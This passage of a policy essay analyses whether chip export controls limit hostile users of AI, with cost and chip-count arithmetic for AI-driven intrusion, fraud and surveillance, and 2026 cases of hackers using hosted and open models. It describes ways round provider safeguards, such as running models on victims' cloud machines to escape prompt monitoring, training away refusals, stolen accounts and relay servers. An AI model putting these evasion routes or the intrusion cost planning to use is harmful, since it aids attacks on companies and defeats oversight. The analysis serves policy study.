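Large amounts of computing power help most in the upper rows of the table, where a model rarely succeeds. A user whose model succeeds 30% of the time gains little from more than ten attempts. Improving the model can also reduce the number of attempts needed. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's report that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. At that rate, two attempts give an 84% chance of at least one success, about the same as five attempts at 30%.

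#### Longer attempts or more of them

A user can also use computing power to make each attempt longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests from March 2026 in which models had up to 50 million tokens for each hacking exercise. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A 50-million-token run cost around $10 on average and always less than $60.

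AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The 5% is an average over many tasks, so using it as p in the formula would be a mistake. The formula would then give 72% for 25 attempts at 2 million tokens each, which use the same 50 million tokens. But a model may solve a few of the tasks nearly every time and the rest never, in which case repeating short attempts gains very little.

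McFadyen and colleagues tested whether dividing a token budget among several attempts raises success. On Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, dividing 10 million tokens among ten attempts raised success from 65.7% to 72.0%. On long programming and mathematics tasks, the gain was less than three percentage points. Newer models generally gained less from dividing the budget than older ones, and a few did worse.

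AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a hacker who split 100 million tokens into ten equal attempts would probably have failed every time. AISI also found that the number of tokens a task needs rises with the time it would take a skilled person, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. The longest tasks are hard to run on a single slow machine. A laptop writing 41 tokens a second would take nine months to produce a billion tokens, although much of an agent's total is earlier text that it rereads, which is faster than writing.

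These budgets are still cheap. AISI and Irregular, the security firm that took part in the March tests, recommend measuring cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $60 an attempt and a 30% success rate, this comes to $200. A stronger model with a larger budget could cost several times as much and still be affordable for a criminal group. In a separate project, AISI had a model look for weaknesses in a cloud system, and it found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens.

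#### When the defender notices

The attempts on AISI's range were probably close to independent, because nothing on the network responded to failed attempts. AISI notes that the range had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network.

A real company may notice a failed attempt and fix the weakness it targeted. If p started at 0.3 and halved after each failure, five attempts would have a 48% chance of success instead of 83%, and no number of further attempts would raise it to 50%. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) offers some evidence that defenders can have effects of this size. Attacking agents succeeded 41 to 100% of the time on its undefended networks. When another AI agent defended, it kept the attacker out of all 15 machines on one military network. On a company network, the attacker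 took three times as long and captured 45% fewer machines.

More chips help less against such a defender than the formula implies. They let the hacker make more attempts in parallel, before the company reacts to the first failure, but a burst of attempts is also easier to notice. Against a poorly defended network, a few long attempts are usually enough if the model is capable of succeeding. A hacker with enough hardware to run only one copy of the model can make those attempts one after another, so a shortage of chips delays the attack by days or weeks.

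### Volume

When harm grows with volume, the number of chips a hostile user needs depends on how many targets he wants to reach and how many tokens each one takes:

chips needed = targets per day × tokens per target ÷ tokens one chip can process per day.

An H100 at 30% of its maximum speed can process about 475 million tokens a day for a 27-billion-parameter model. For Kimi K3, its share of the work is about 123 million tokens a day. The table applies these rates to six uses. The figure of 100 million tokens for an intrusion is AISI's budget for The Last Ones. The figure for staff work is based on an assumed eight one-hour tasks per person at 2 million tokens each, in line with AISI's "millions" of tokens for an hour. The other amounts are round numbers chosen to show the scale.

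| Use | Targets per day | Tokens per target | Model | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored fraud messages | 10 million messages | 300 | 27 billion parameters | 7 |
| Reading private messages | 10 million people | 5,000 | 27 billion parameters | 105 |
| Persuasive conversations | 10 million people | 6,000 | 27 billion parameters | 126 |
| Military staff work | 10,000 people | 16 million | Kimi K3 | 1,300 |
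| Network intrusion | 10,000 networks | 100 million | Kimi K3 | 8,100 |
| Watching cameras | 1 million cameras | 21.6 million | 27 billion parameters | 45,000 |

The estimates for staff work and intrusion may be several times too high, since software can store the results of processing earlier text instead of processing it again. Idle time and uneven demand tend to make all six estimates too low.

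Fraud needs very little computing power. Seven H100s would rent for under $1,000 a day at the rate used earlier, and three times as many, to allow for waste, would still cost less than $3,000 a day. One laptop could write more than 11,000 messages a day. A gang that sends ten million messages also has to find recipients, get past spam filters and move the money, and these tasks will probably limit it before a shortage of chips does.

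Persuasion takes more tokens because a conversation goes back and forth. A well-funded campaign could still rent 126 chips for about $17,000 a day. But ten million conversations would not necessarily change many minds, and more computing power would not by itself make people willing to talk to a machine.

The computing power needed for surveillance depends on what a government wants to watch. A hundred or so chips could process the text messages of a mid-sized country, but video takes far more. The estimate in the table assumes that the system processes one frame a second at 250 tokens per frame, or 21.6 million tokens per camera per day. The 45,000 chips needed for video would cost about $1.2 billion at $26,000 each. A government could use far fewer chips by having small specialised programs recognise faces and number plates and sending only suspicious scenes to the large model, but the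 surveillance would be less thorough.

A military would need computing power on this scale every day, for many kinds of work. The 1,300 chips cover only 10,000 staff, and the number needed grows in proportion to the number of users and the length of reasoning per task. Military use is the clearest case in which losing access to chips would reduce what a hostile user can do.

Fraud and network intrusion both do more harm as the number of attempts grows, but trying to break into a network takes about 300,000 times as many tokens as writing a fraudulent message. Chip scarcity affects mass intrusion and intensive surveillance but has little effect on mass-produced text.

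### Inference scaling

Some people think that recent changes in how models work give chip controls a new way to limit misuse. Besides spending more on training, developers now let a model reason for longer, or use tools and check its work, each time it runs. Researchers call this inference scaling, and it makes the best results more expensive to produce.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a case in which training stalls at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 while the computing power used to run each copy of a model grows a hundredfold. The same stock of chips could then run only one hundredth as many copies. Stealing the weights would save little money, because most of the cost would come from running the model. Open weights would also become less attractive to users and less worrying to everyone else.

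In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, the host, Jordan Schneider, argued that if answers take minutes or an hour of computing, nations will need far more chips for their economies and defence, which strengthens the case for export controls. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the Sastry paper, replied, "Exactly." The forum post *Scaling inference* extends the argument to terrorists, who would struggle to pay for enough computing to get much out of a stolen frontier model.

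Heim and Schneider were talking about nations, where their argument fits the arithmetic above. A military that needs ten times as many tokens for every task needs ten times as many chips. The argument is much weaker for terrorists. Ord points out that someone who wants high performance on a few tasks, such as acquiring information about chemical or biological weapons, may benefit from inference scaling. They can use a lot of computing power on those few tasks to get results from a weaker model that would otherwise have required a stronger one.

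The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference. That would raise AISI's average cost per run from $10 to about $250. Almost any criminal could pay that once, but the cost of 10,000 runs would rise from $100,000 to about $2.5 million, which many could not pay.

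Extra inference can't fully substitute for a stronger model. MIRI finds that it brings diminishing returns and that performance eventually levels off, so a weak model can't match a strong one on every task however long it runs. This supports the indirect argument, since keeping the published models weak would put some abilities out of reach however much computing power a user had. But it also means that additional chips stop helping a user past a certain point. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off on The Last Ones within the 100 million tokens they allowed, at a high but not perfect score.

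Newer models may also need less computing power for the same job. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set of narrower hacking exercises, using only 2.5 million tokens for each. The hardest tasks at any given time take a lot of computing power at inference, but a better model may do some of them with little a year later.

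Ord also thinks that export controls will probably become less effective at limiting the spread of AI. Training a large model requires many chips in one place, with fast links between them, but a group could run a hundred copies of a model in a hundred different buildings. Much of the computing could come from chips that are poor for training but good for inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* criticized the American rules of the time for concentrating on training hardware and leaving China able to buy such a chip, Nvidia's H20.

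Governments could instead ask companies that run models for others to monitor how customers use them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models, and finds that fifteen are based on technology already in commercial use. They work when the company hosting the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself, and Ansari considers models on people's own machines a gap in coverage. Governments can restrain those users only by limiting how many chips they can get.

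Ord has become a little more cautious about the overall effect. The earlier version of his paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), said that rapid growth in inference would make open-weight models less important. The October version says it would make them "somewhat" less important.

### One copy, a hundred, ten thousand

Suppose a criminal group of five people runs one copy of an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was in April 2026. Suppose also that each attempt on a weakly defended network takes a day and succeeds 30% of the time, and that failures don't alert anyone.

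With one copy, the group can ask for any advice the model can give. The group has an 83% chance of breaking into a chosen network within five days. If it instead targets a different network each day, it can expect to break into nine a month.

A hundred copies of the model give a group of five people no better advice than one copy does, unless one of the five knows enough to choose among the answers. Ten copies give the group a 97% chance of breaking into a chosen network on the first day, so the other ninety can add less than three percentage points. If the group uses all hundred copies against different networks, it breaks into about 900 a month. Five people can't go through 900 companies' files by hand, so the group will have to use some of its copies to sort the stolen files.

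Ten thousand copies could in theory produce 90,000 break-ins a month, but the group would need to find 300,000 weakly defended networks to attack. If most of the networks were well defended and only 1% of attacks succeeded, it would get 3,000 break-ins. By the estimate in the table, it would also need about 8,100 H100s, which would cost over $1 million a day to rent. A state could pay this, but few gangs could, and a company selling or renting out the chips would be more likely to notice an order of that size.

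A chip control that cut the number of model copies the group could run from ten thousand to a hundred would prevent 99% of its mass break-ins, but the group could still enter its chosen network on the first day. With only one copy, breaking into that network would take most of a week, and the group would still have all the advice it had with ten thousand.

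## Where hostile users have found their computing power

Hostile users who lack chips might still rent computing power, pay for a model that somebody else hosts, or steal access to either. The direct argument also assumes that these routes are closed to them. In the autumn of 2026, security companies and governments published enough detail about real attacks to show which routes hackers take.

The published cases probably understate private use of open weights. Investigators usually learn which model a group used because the group left a server or its logs exposed, or because the company hosting the model noticed. Neither happens when a careful group runs a private copy on its own machines.

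A hacker's use of an open model through its developer's own paid service is also weak evidence about open weights, because the hacker needs an account and could have done the same thing if the developer had kept the weights secret.

### A campaign run mainly on DeepSeek

ARTEX is a program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents. A Chinese developer published it in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. ARTEX has no model of its own, so each user has to supply one.

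CrowdStrike, an American security company, described the best-documented case on 29 October. A group that it calls Vapor Panda and links to China began using ARTEX on 17 October, with one ARTEX controller directing the whole operation. CrowdStrike said the group targeted "more than 200 distinct organizations worldwide", in at least 14 countries, over 11 days (quoted in National Law Review, 2026). They included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers, and American semiconductor and defence firms.

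It is less clear how many of these attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike's report confirms activity inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike: Vapor Panda used ARTEX AI on 140 targets* (2026) reports that the company told the news site CyberScoop the group had compromised about 140. That figure includes intrusions CrowdStrike infers with only moderate confidence. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said that a human hacker typically issues up to 40 commands an hour and that ARTEX could issue more than 1,500.

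Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* reports that the group ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Where DeepSeek ran is unknown. The group could have downloaded the weights, but a hosted service seems more likely, because CrowdStrike writes of "commercially available LLMs" and iTnews reports that ARTEX can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI or to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. This evidence is not conclusive, since software for running a private copy often offers the same interface.

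Microsoft attributed another ARTEX campaign to Storm-0940, a separate group aligned with China. The group attacked customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a data-storage service, and in several cases went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. iTnews's account of Microsoft's findings does not identify the model or its host. Accounts of the damage conflict. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) says the attack gave access to more than 2,250 downstream customers' systems, while Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026), based on the same FBI alert, describes unauthorised attempts to sign in to them.

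A third campaign stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike thinks it was likely the work of one person in China.

The FBI alert of 13 November is the broadest evidence on which models these users choose. On ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributed this to the models' balance of capability and cost, and to their lack of observable guardrails. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed on the internet, though an exposed console does not prove an attack.

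### What one intrusion costs

CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda's planning agents took in roughly 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. That is fourteen times the token budget AISI allowed for its simulated company network, so the earlier estimate of 8,100 H100s for 10,000 intrusions a day may be too low for real targets.

Much of the 1.4 billion was probably earlier text that the agents reread, which costs a provider little if it has kept the results in a cache. DeepSeek passes some of this saving on to customers. In late 2025 it charged $0.28 per million tokens of new input to its V3.2 model, and $0.028 per million for input already in its cache. At those prices,

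cost with no caching = 1,400 × $0.28 = $392,

cost with 90% cached = 140 × $0.28 + 1,260 × $0.028 ≈ $75.

The 90% figure is an assumption, and the estimate leaves out the model's output and anything the agents below the planners read. CrowdStrike has not said which DeepSeek model the group used or what it paid. Even at ten times the price, though, the uncached bill would be only $3,920.

The earlier method of counting operations turns the same tokens into chip time. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, it gives

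1.4 × 10⁹ × 26 × 10⁹ ÷ (0.3 × 990 × 10¹²) ≈ 123,000 seconds,

or 34 chip-hours. Kimi K3 uses eight times as many parameters per token and would need eight times as long.

| Model | H100-hours, no caching | Rent at $5.60 an hour | H100-hours, 90% cached | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 | $190 | 3.4 | $19 |
| Kimi K3 | 272 | $1,530 | 27 | $150 |

These are minimum figures. They ignore the extra computation needed to process an agent's long history, and neither model fits on a single chip. In practice, a group might rent four H100s for a working day to run V4 Flash.

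Even the whole campaign needed little computing power. If each of 200 targets had taken 1.4 billion tokens, running V4 Flash would have required about 6,800 chip-hours, or 26 H100s for 11 days. The real total was probably much lower, because the group got no further than an attempt at many of its targets.

If the group did use DeepSeek's own service, export controls could have affected the group only by leaving DeepSeek with fewer chips, which would have forced the company to raise its prices or turn customers away. Higher prices would drive away students and small businesses well before a spy who values a foreign ministry's mail at far more than $392.

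### Why hackers have left Kimi K3 alone

The best evidence that hardware costs restrain hostile users comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company. Its researchers told a news agency in August 2026, in an article that NDTV carried, that they had yet to record an incident involving Kimi K3, which they believe is too expensive for hackers to run. If they are right, state-backed hackers are not using one of the strongest models that anyone can download because they can't afford the computing power.

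The security company TeamT5 has obtained scripts and logs that show groups affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. A group called Grimfengxi used it to write attack code, and another, Teleboyi, used it to map a company's internet domains. A third, Huapi, used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. TeamT5 says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI, though other things may also have changed over that time.

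The finding about K3 deserves somewhat less weight because Moonshot AI had released the model only on 16 July, which gave hackers a few weeks to adopt it and researchers a few weeks to catch them. TeamT5 also admits that it can't always tell which model a group used. By November, the FBI had listed Kimi among the models that ARTEX can use, but this doesn't show that anyone has used K3 in an attack.

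The two models also differ in more than price. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said that hackers favour DeepSeek because it is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails." Someone with a private copy of a model can cheaply train away its refusals, so guardrails matter mostly to people who use a hosted service or don't want the trouble. DeepSeek's popularity is therefore weaker evidence about open weights than it seems. The attraction may also fade, because some Chinese laboratories have since cut their models' hacking abilities.

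Whether K3 is "prohibitively expensive" must depend on what a group wants to do with it. At the rents in the table, using K3 instead of V4 Flash would add about $1,300 to the cost of one intrusion. The same article describes a Chinese startup of about ten people that sold hacking software for $44,500 to $74,000, and its customers could surely pay the extra $1,300 for a target they cared about. Over 200 targets, K3 would cost about $305,000, compared with $38,000 for V4 Flash. Buying enough H100s to run a private copy would cost over $600,000 upfront. So the price of computing power plausibly keeps K3 out of mass campaigns, but a group that wants to break into one particular network could still use it.

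Such a group can also use closed American models. TeamT5 found that a group called Slime22 had used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network. The startup's staff had consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. In both cases an American company's hosting operation supplied the computing power, so the hackers had to get past safeguards and account rules instead of finding chips.

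Deepwatch, a security vendor, describes a suspected Chinese state campaign whose operators used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, for reasoning and Claude Code, which runs on a closed model, to carry out the steps. In a separate case, Deepwatch found that an attacker called "knaithe" had used DeepSeek for reconnaissance through an open-source agent program, but the automated break-in stalled and he continued by hand.

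### Open models on other people's machines

Some hackers have used open weights in ways that would not work with a closed model. Google's threat-intelligence researchers suspect that UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had already broken into. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* explains that the model could then run on the victim's computing resources. According to SiliconANGLE, this kept commercial services from monitoring the group's prompts.

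A chip control could hardly have prevented this, because the victims, or the cloud companies they rented from, had presumably bought the chips lawfully and were using them for ordinary work. Google's suspicion is not a firm attribution, and the model's name and size are unknown. A small model would have been easier to hide than a large one, because a sudden demand for dozens of chips shows up on a bill.

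On 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a more automated system, which its operators had left on an exposed test server. It could find weaknesses in common web software and attack them without a person approving each step, and it appeared to be aimed at French media, entertainment and education websites. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026) reports that the system connected to several models, some frontier and some local. Comments in the configuration files were in Russian, but Realitatea (2026) points out that this doesn't prove the operators live in Russia or work for its government.

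An operator with access to both a local model and a stronger paid one can run routine work on the local copy, which nobody monitors, and pay for the stronger model only where it makes a difference. Chip controls would have to cut off both, but they can't stop someone from running a local model small enough for a gaming card.

An earlier case shows that attackers may need little hardware of their own. In July 2025 Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, malware that it linked with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian military-intelligence group. LameHug sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 32B through an interface run by Hugging Face, and the model returned commands. The infected computer therefore needed no AI chip, and the hackers needed only access keys.

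Hugging Face could have closed the hackers' accounts, but because the model's weights are open, the group could then have moved to another host or run the model itself. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes about 17 GB, which fits on a gaming graphics card. The group apparently used a hosted model, which was more convenient.

People who run open models privately have also become targets. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* (2026) describes a campaign in which criminals searched for AI servers left open to the internet, including servers running Ollama. Decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. An online marketplace sold the resulting access at 40 to 60% below the normal price, so a novice without a suitable computer could use someone else's.

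### Stolen accounts

LLMjacking is the theft of access to somebody else's paid account. Google's security company Mandiant dealt with several incidents in 2026. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day and that the worst bills reached about $1 million. At $5.60 per chip-hour, $100,000 would rent about 740 H100s for a day. This comparison only shows the scale of the theft, because the thieves mostly used hosted models.

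This theft has become a trade in which some groups break in and others pool the stolen access and sell subscriptions. A service called Jet Night charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models, compared with $100 to $250 for a lawful subscription. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

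Other resellers exploit free offers. Poison Claude advertised access to several Claude models at 5 to 15% of Anthropic's price, and said on its website that it provided this access by pooling accounts with free cloud credits. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that a configuration error revealed that the service had 881 users.

A hacking operation can even use stolen access to computing power to steal more of it. Amazon's security researchers captured records from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The agents collected other people's access keys, tested them and added the ones that worked to a shared pool, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Keys from the pool were then used to run the models that searched for more keys.

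Some thieves gain access to the hardware itself. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, documented an intruder who used a victim's hosted models and also started machines with graphics processors on the victim's account to train a model.

Computing power is still scarce enough that stolen access to it sells on the black market. SecurityBrief US reports Google's finding that the average price of stolen AI-related accounts more than doubled in 2026, and that the cost of premium models and large-scale computing is driving the thefts. Scarcity therefore affects criminals mostly by making theft more attractive. Lawful customers pay full price and are sometimes also billed for what thieves use.

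### Armies

The first well-known case of military use of an open model needed very few chips, although a chip shortage ought to matter most to a military. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model. They used about 100,000 military dialogue records to adapt it for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's licence forbade military use, but this made no practical difference once the researchers had the weights.

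A model of ChatBIT's size takes about 7 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so a gaming card from several years earlier could run it. Nobody showed that the army had put ChatBIT into service. It demonstrates that a military can adapt an open model, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how many copies the military could run at once.

In October 2025, Reuters found DeepSeek named in about a dozen procurement notices from the Chinese army that year. In February, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's technology. Researchers connected with the army still mentioned Nvidia's A100, an export-controlled chip, in patent applications, but Reuters could not establish whether they had bought the chips before the controls began. Other documents mentioned Huawei's chips.

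These are plans, prototypes and claims by sellers. They are consistent with the view that controls could limit how widely an army uses AI, but they don't measure any such limit. In August 2026, The Hacker News cited another Reuters report that Chinese military researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic systems. This is a way to get some of the benefit of American chips without having them.

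The table sets the main cases side by side. Where it says "unknown", investigators may know more than they have published.

| Case | Model | Hardware | Could chip controls have touched it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek; second model unknown | Unknown, probably a hosted service | Only by making the service scarcer or dearer |
| Storm-0940, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
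| Grimfengxi, Teleboyi and Huapi, by August 2026 | DeepSeek (for Huapi, probably) | Unknown | Unlikely at this scale |
| Slime22, by August 2026 | Claude Code | Anthropic's hosted service | No |
| UNC6508 (suspected), 2026 | Open-weight model, name unknown | Stolen, in victims' cloud systems | No |
| Russian-language system, November 2026 | Several frontier and local models, names unknown | Partly hosted; local hardware unknown | Unknown for the local part |
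| LameHug, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Hosted, through Hugging Face | No; the model also fits on a gaming card |
| ChatBIT, 2024 | Llama, 13 billion parameters | Unknown | Hardly; the model is small |
| Chinese army's plans for DeepSeek, 2025 | DeepSeek | Mostly unknown; some Nvidia and Huawei chips | Yes, if the army wants to use it widely |

None of the hacking groups is known to have bought a cluster of controlled chips. The premise that hostile users can't get computing power another way therefore looks false for hackers. It may still hold for armies, because the other routes are less useful to them.

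### Checking the customers

Most of these routes involve a company that rents out chips or hosts a model. Advocates of chip controls can reply that such companies should identify their customers, as banks must. This would extend the controls from the sale of chips to their use.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, keep records such as names, addresses and means of payment, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that might help with malicious hacking. The department had issued no final rule when the administration changed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on a different order, which Trump had signed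 in 2021. A November 2026 rule addresses remote access through export law instead.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had argued for customer checks in a 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wrote that rented computing power is easier to govern than sold chips in one respect, because a provider can limit the quantity and cut a customer off at any time. They wanted a threshold high enough to cover only developers of frontier models, and they thought the scheme would need other countries to join.

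*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and others, proposes a larger role for cloud companies. They would secure their customers' models, keep records, check customers' claims about their work, and act against those who break the rules. They could do much of this with information they already hold for billing, such as how many chips a customer rents and for how long.

Both papers are mainly about people who train large models, and controlling access to computing power makes sense for that group. The Vapor Panda intrusion would have taken only about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations on V4 Flash. The executive order that Trump revoked had required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about 2.7 million times as many. A threshold low enough to cover the intrusion would also cover a student who rents four chips for an afternoon.

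Billing records would not help much either, because a hacking agent and an agent that a company uses to repair its software both read long histories and issue short commands at all hours. Identity checks avoid the problem of a threshold because they can apply to everyone, but knowing a customer's name does not give a provider a reason to suspect them.

Stolen accounts weaken cloud providers' checks on their customers. In one campaign that CrowdStrike observed in May, a provider required customers to submit a form explaining their purpose before it unlocked its AI models. According to SiliconANGLE, the intruder had taken over a real customer's account and filled in the form. That customer had already passed whatever identity check the provider made.

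Resellers also hide their customers behind relay servers. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reports that Team Cymru, which studies internet traffic, identified more than 80,000 relays that help people in China use American models. Each relay pools accounts and passes on its users' requests, so the American company sees only the relay. The first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency have warned that Chinese AI developers use such relays too. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the agencies advised American companies to look for accounts whose usage doesn't match their subscription, and to share what they find.

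People who don't want to steal accounts can create new ones. Verdict's *Google’s threat unit confirms first AI-driven large-scale exploit* reports Google's finding that attackers had automated registration and moved from one trial account to the next. Stricter identity checks might help somewhat, because a new verified identity is harder to get than a new email address.

American rules also don't cover hosts that neither belong to American companies nor resell their services. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reports that attackers ran a hacking tool, an offshoot of ARTEX, on Alibaba's cloud. The model may have run elsewhere, but Alibaba also rents out AI chips. DeepSeek offers its own models from China. Any host in any country can offer an open-weight model, so a hacker whom one company turns away can go to another, whereas to use a closed model he has to deceive the developer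 or one of its few partners.

The last objection is privacy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including hacking, fraud and surveillance, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic was watching the use of its own model, but a company that only rents out chips normally can't see what runs on them, and its customers pay partly for that privacy. Hospitals, banks and law firms would not want a chip provider to inspect their work. Heim and his co-authors hoped for methods that would verify a few facts about a job without revealing the rest, but knowing that a customer is running a language model wouldn't show what the customer is asking it.

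Customer checks might still catch large orders. A group that wanted thousands of H100s for mass intrusion would have to explain the order to a provider or split it among many false customers. The checks might also deter a lone novice, who has no stolen identity and would have to give his own name. But he is also the user most likely to be satisfied with a model he can run on a gaming card without a provider.

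## What chip export controls cover and what they miss

Hackers have managed with stolen accounts, hosted models and a few rented chips. A user who needs thousands of chips for months can't easily get them that way. Such a user has to buy the chips or sign a contract to rent them, and US export law may block either transaction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules for chips. It can require a licence for chips that leave the United States and for many that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS approves or denies each application, so its policy on granting licences matters as much as its list of chips that need one.

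### How a chip comes under control

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation.

An H100 performs at most 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same product, so a manufacturer can't get under a limit by quoting the speed in a different format.

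Since late 2023, the main category of controlled chips has included those with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. It also includes slower chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their TPP divided by their area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. Without this density test, a manufacturer could split one fast chip into several small ones that each stayed under the limit.

TPP measures arithmetic performance, which matters most for training, but someone who runs a single private copy of a model depends more on memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China under the 2023 limits, with a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. But the H20 has 96 GB of memory and reads 4 TB a second, compared with the H100's 80 GB and 3.35 TB. By the bandwidth formula, a private user could get up to 267 tokens a second from a 15 GB model on an H20 and up to 223 on an H100. The US government began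 requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, and that summer it agreed to grant them.

Some gaming cards are fast enough to come under the rules for China. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slower version to sell in China. In most other countries, anyone can buy the standard card. When the US government tried to extend chip licensing to the whole world in January 2025, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said gaming chips would be exempt, according to ARPU's *Biden Administration Unveils Strict Chip Controls to Curb China's AI Progress*.

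### From October 2022 to January 2026

BIS announced its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) quotes BIS's reasons, which were China's production of advanced weapons, the speed and accuracy of its military planning, and human rights abuses. These are things a state does with a lot of hardware, and BIS didn't mention criminals or amateurs. The first limit applied to chips with both high speed and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions of its best chips with slower links.

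In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test and added the density test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November. BIS also began to require a licence for chips going to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it.

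The Biden administration's last attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips nearly everywhere and capped the number of chips that many countries could receive. Small orders were exempt. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26,900,000 TPP (total processing performance) per recipient per year, which is about 1,700 H100s. The rule also covered the weights of the strongest closed models but did not restrict the publication of open weights.

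BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to rescind the rule. BIS did warn data centres against training models for companies from China and other embargoed countries. It would treat such work as a red flag for forbidden weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

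In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on selling chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 and more memory. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaces a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of applications to sell such chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000. Nvidia's B200, at 36,000, is well above that limit, while AMD's MI325X, at 20,919, is just below it.

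Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a seller may ship no more than half as many of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The recipient must screen its customers and keep out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country.

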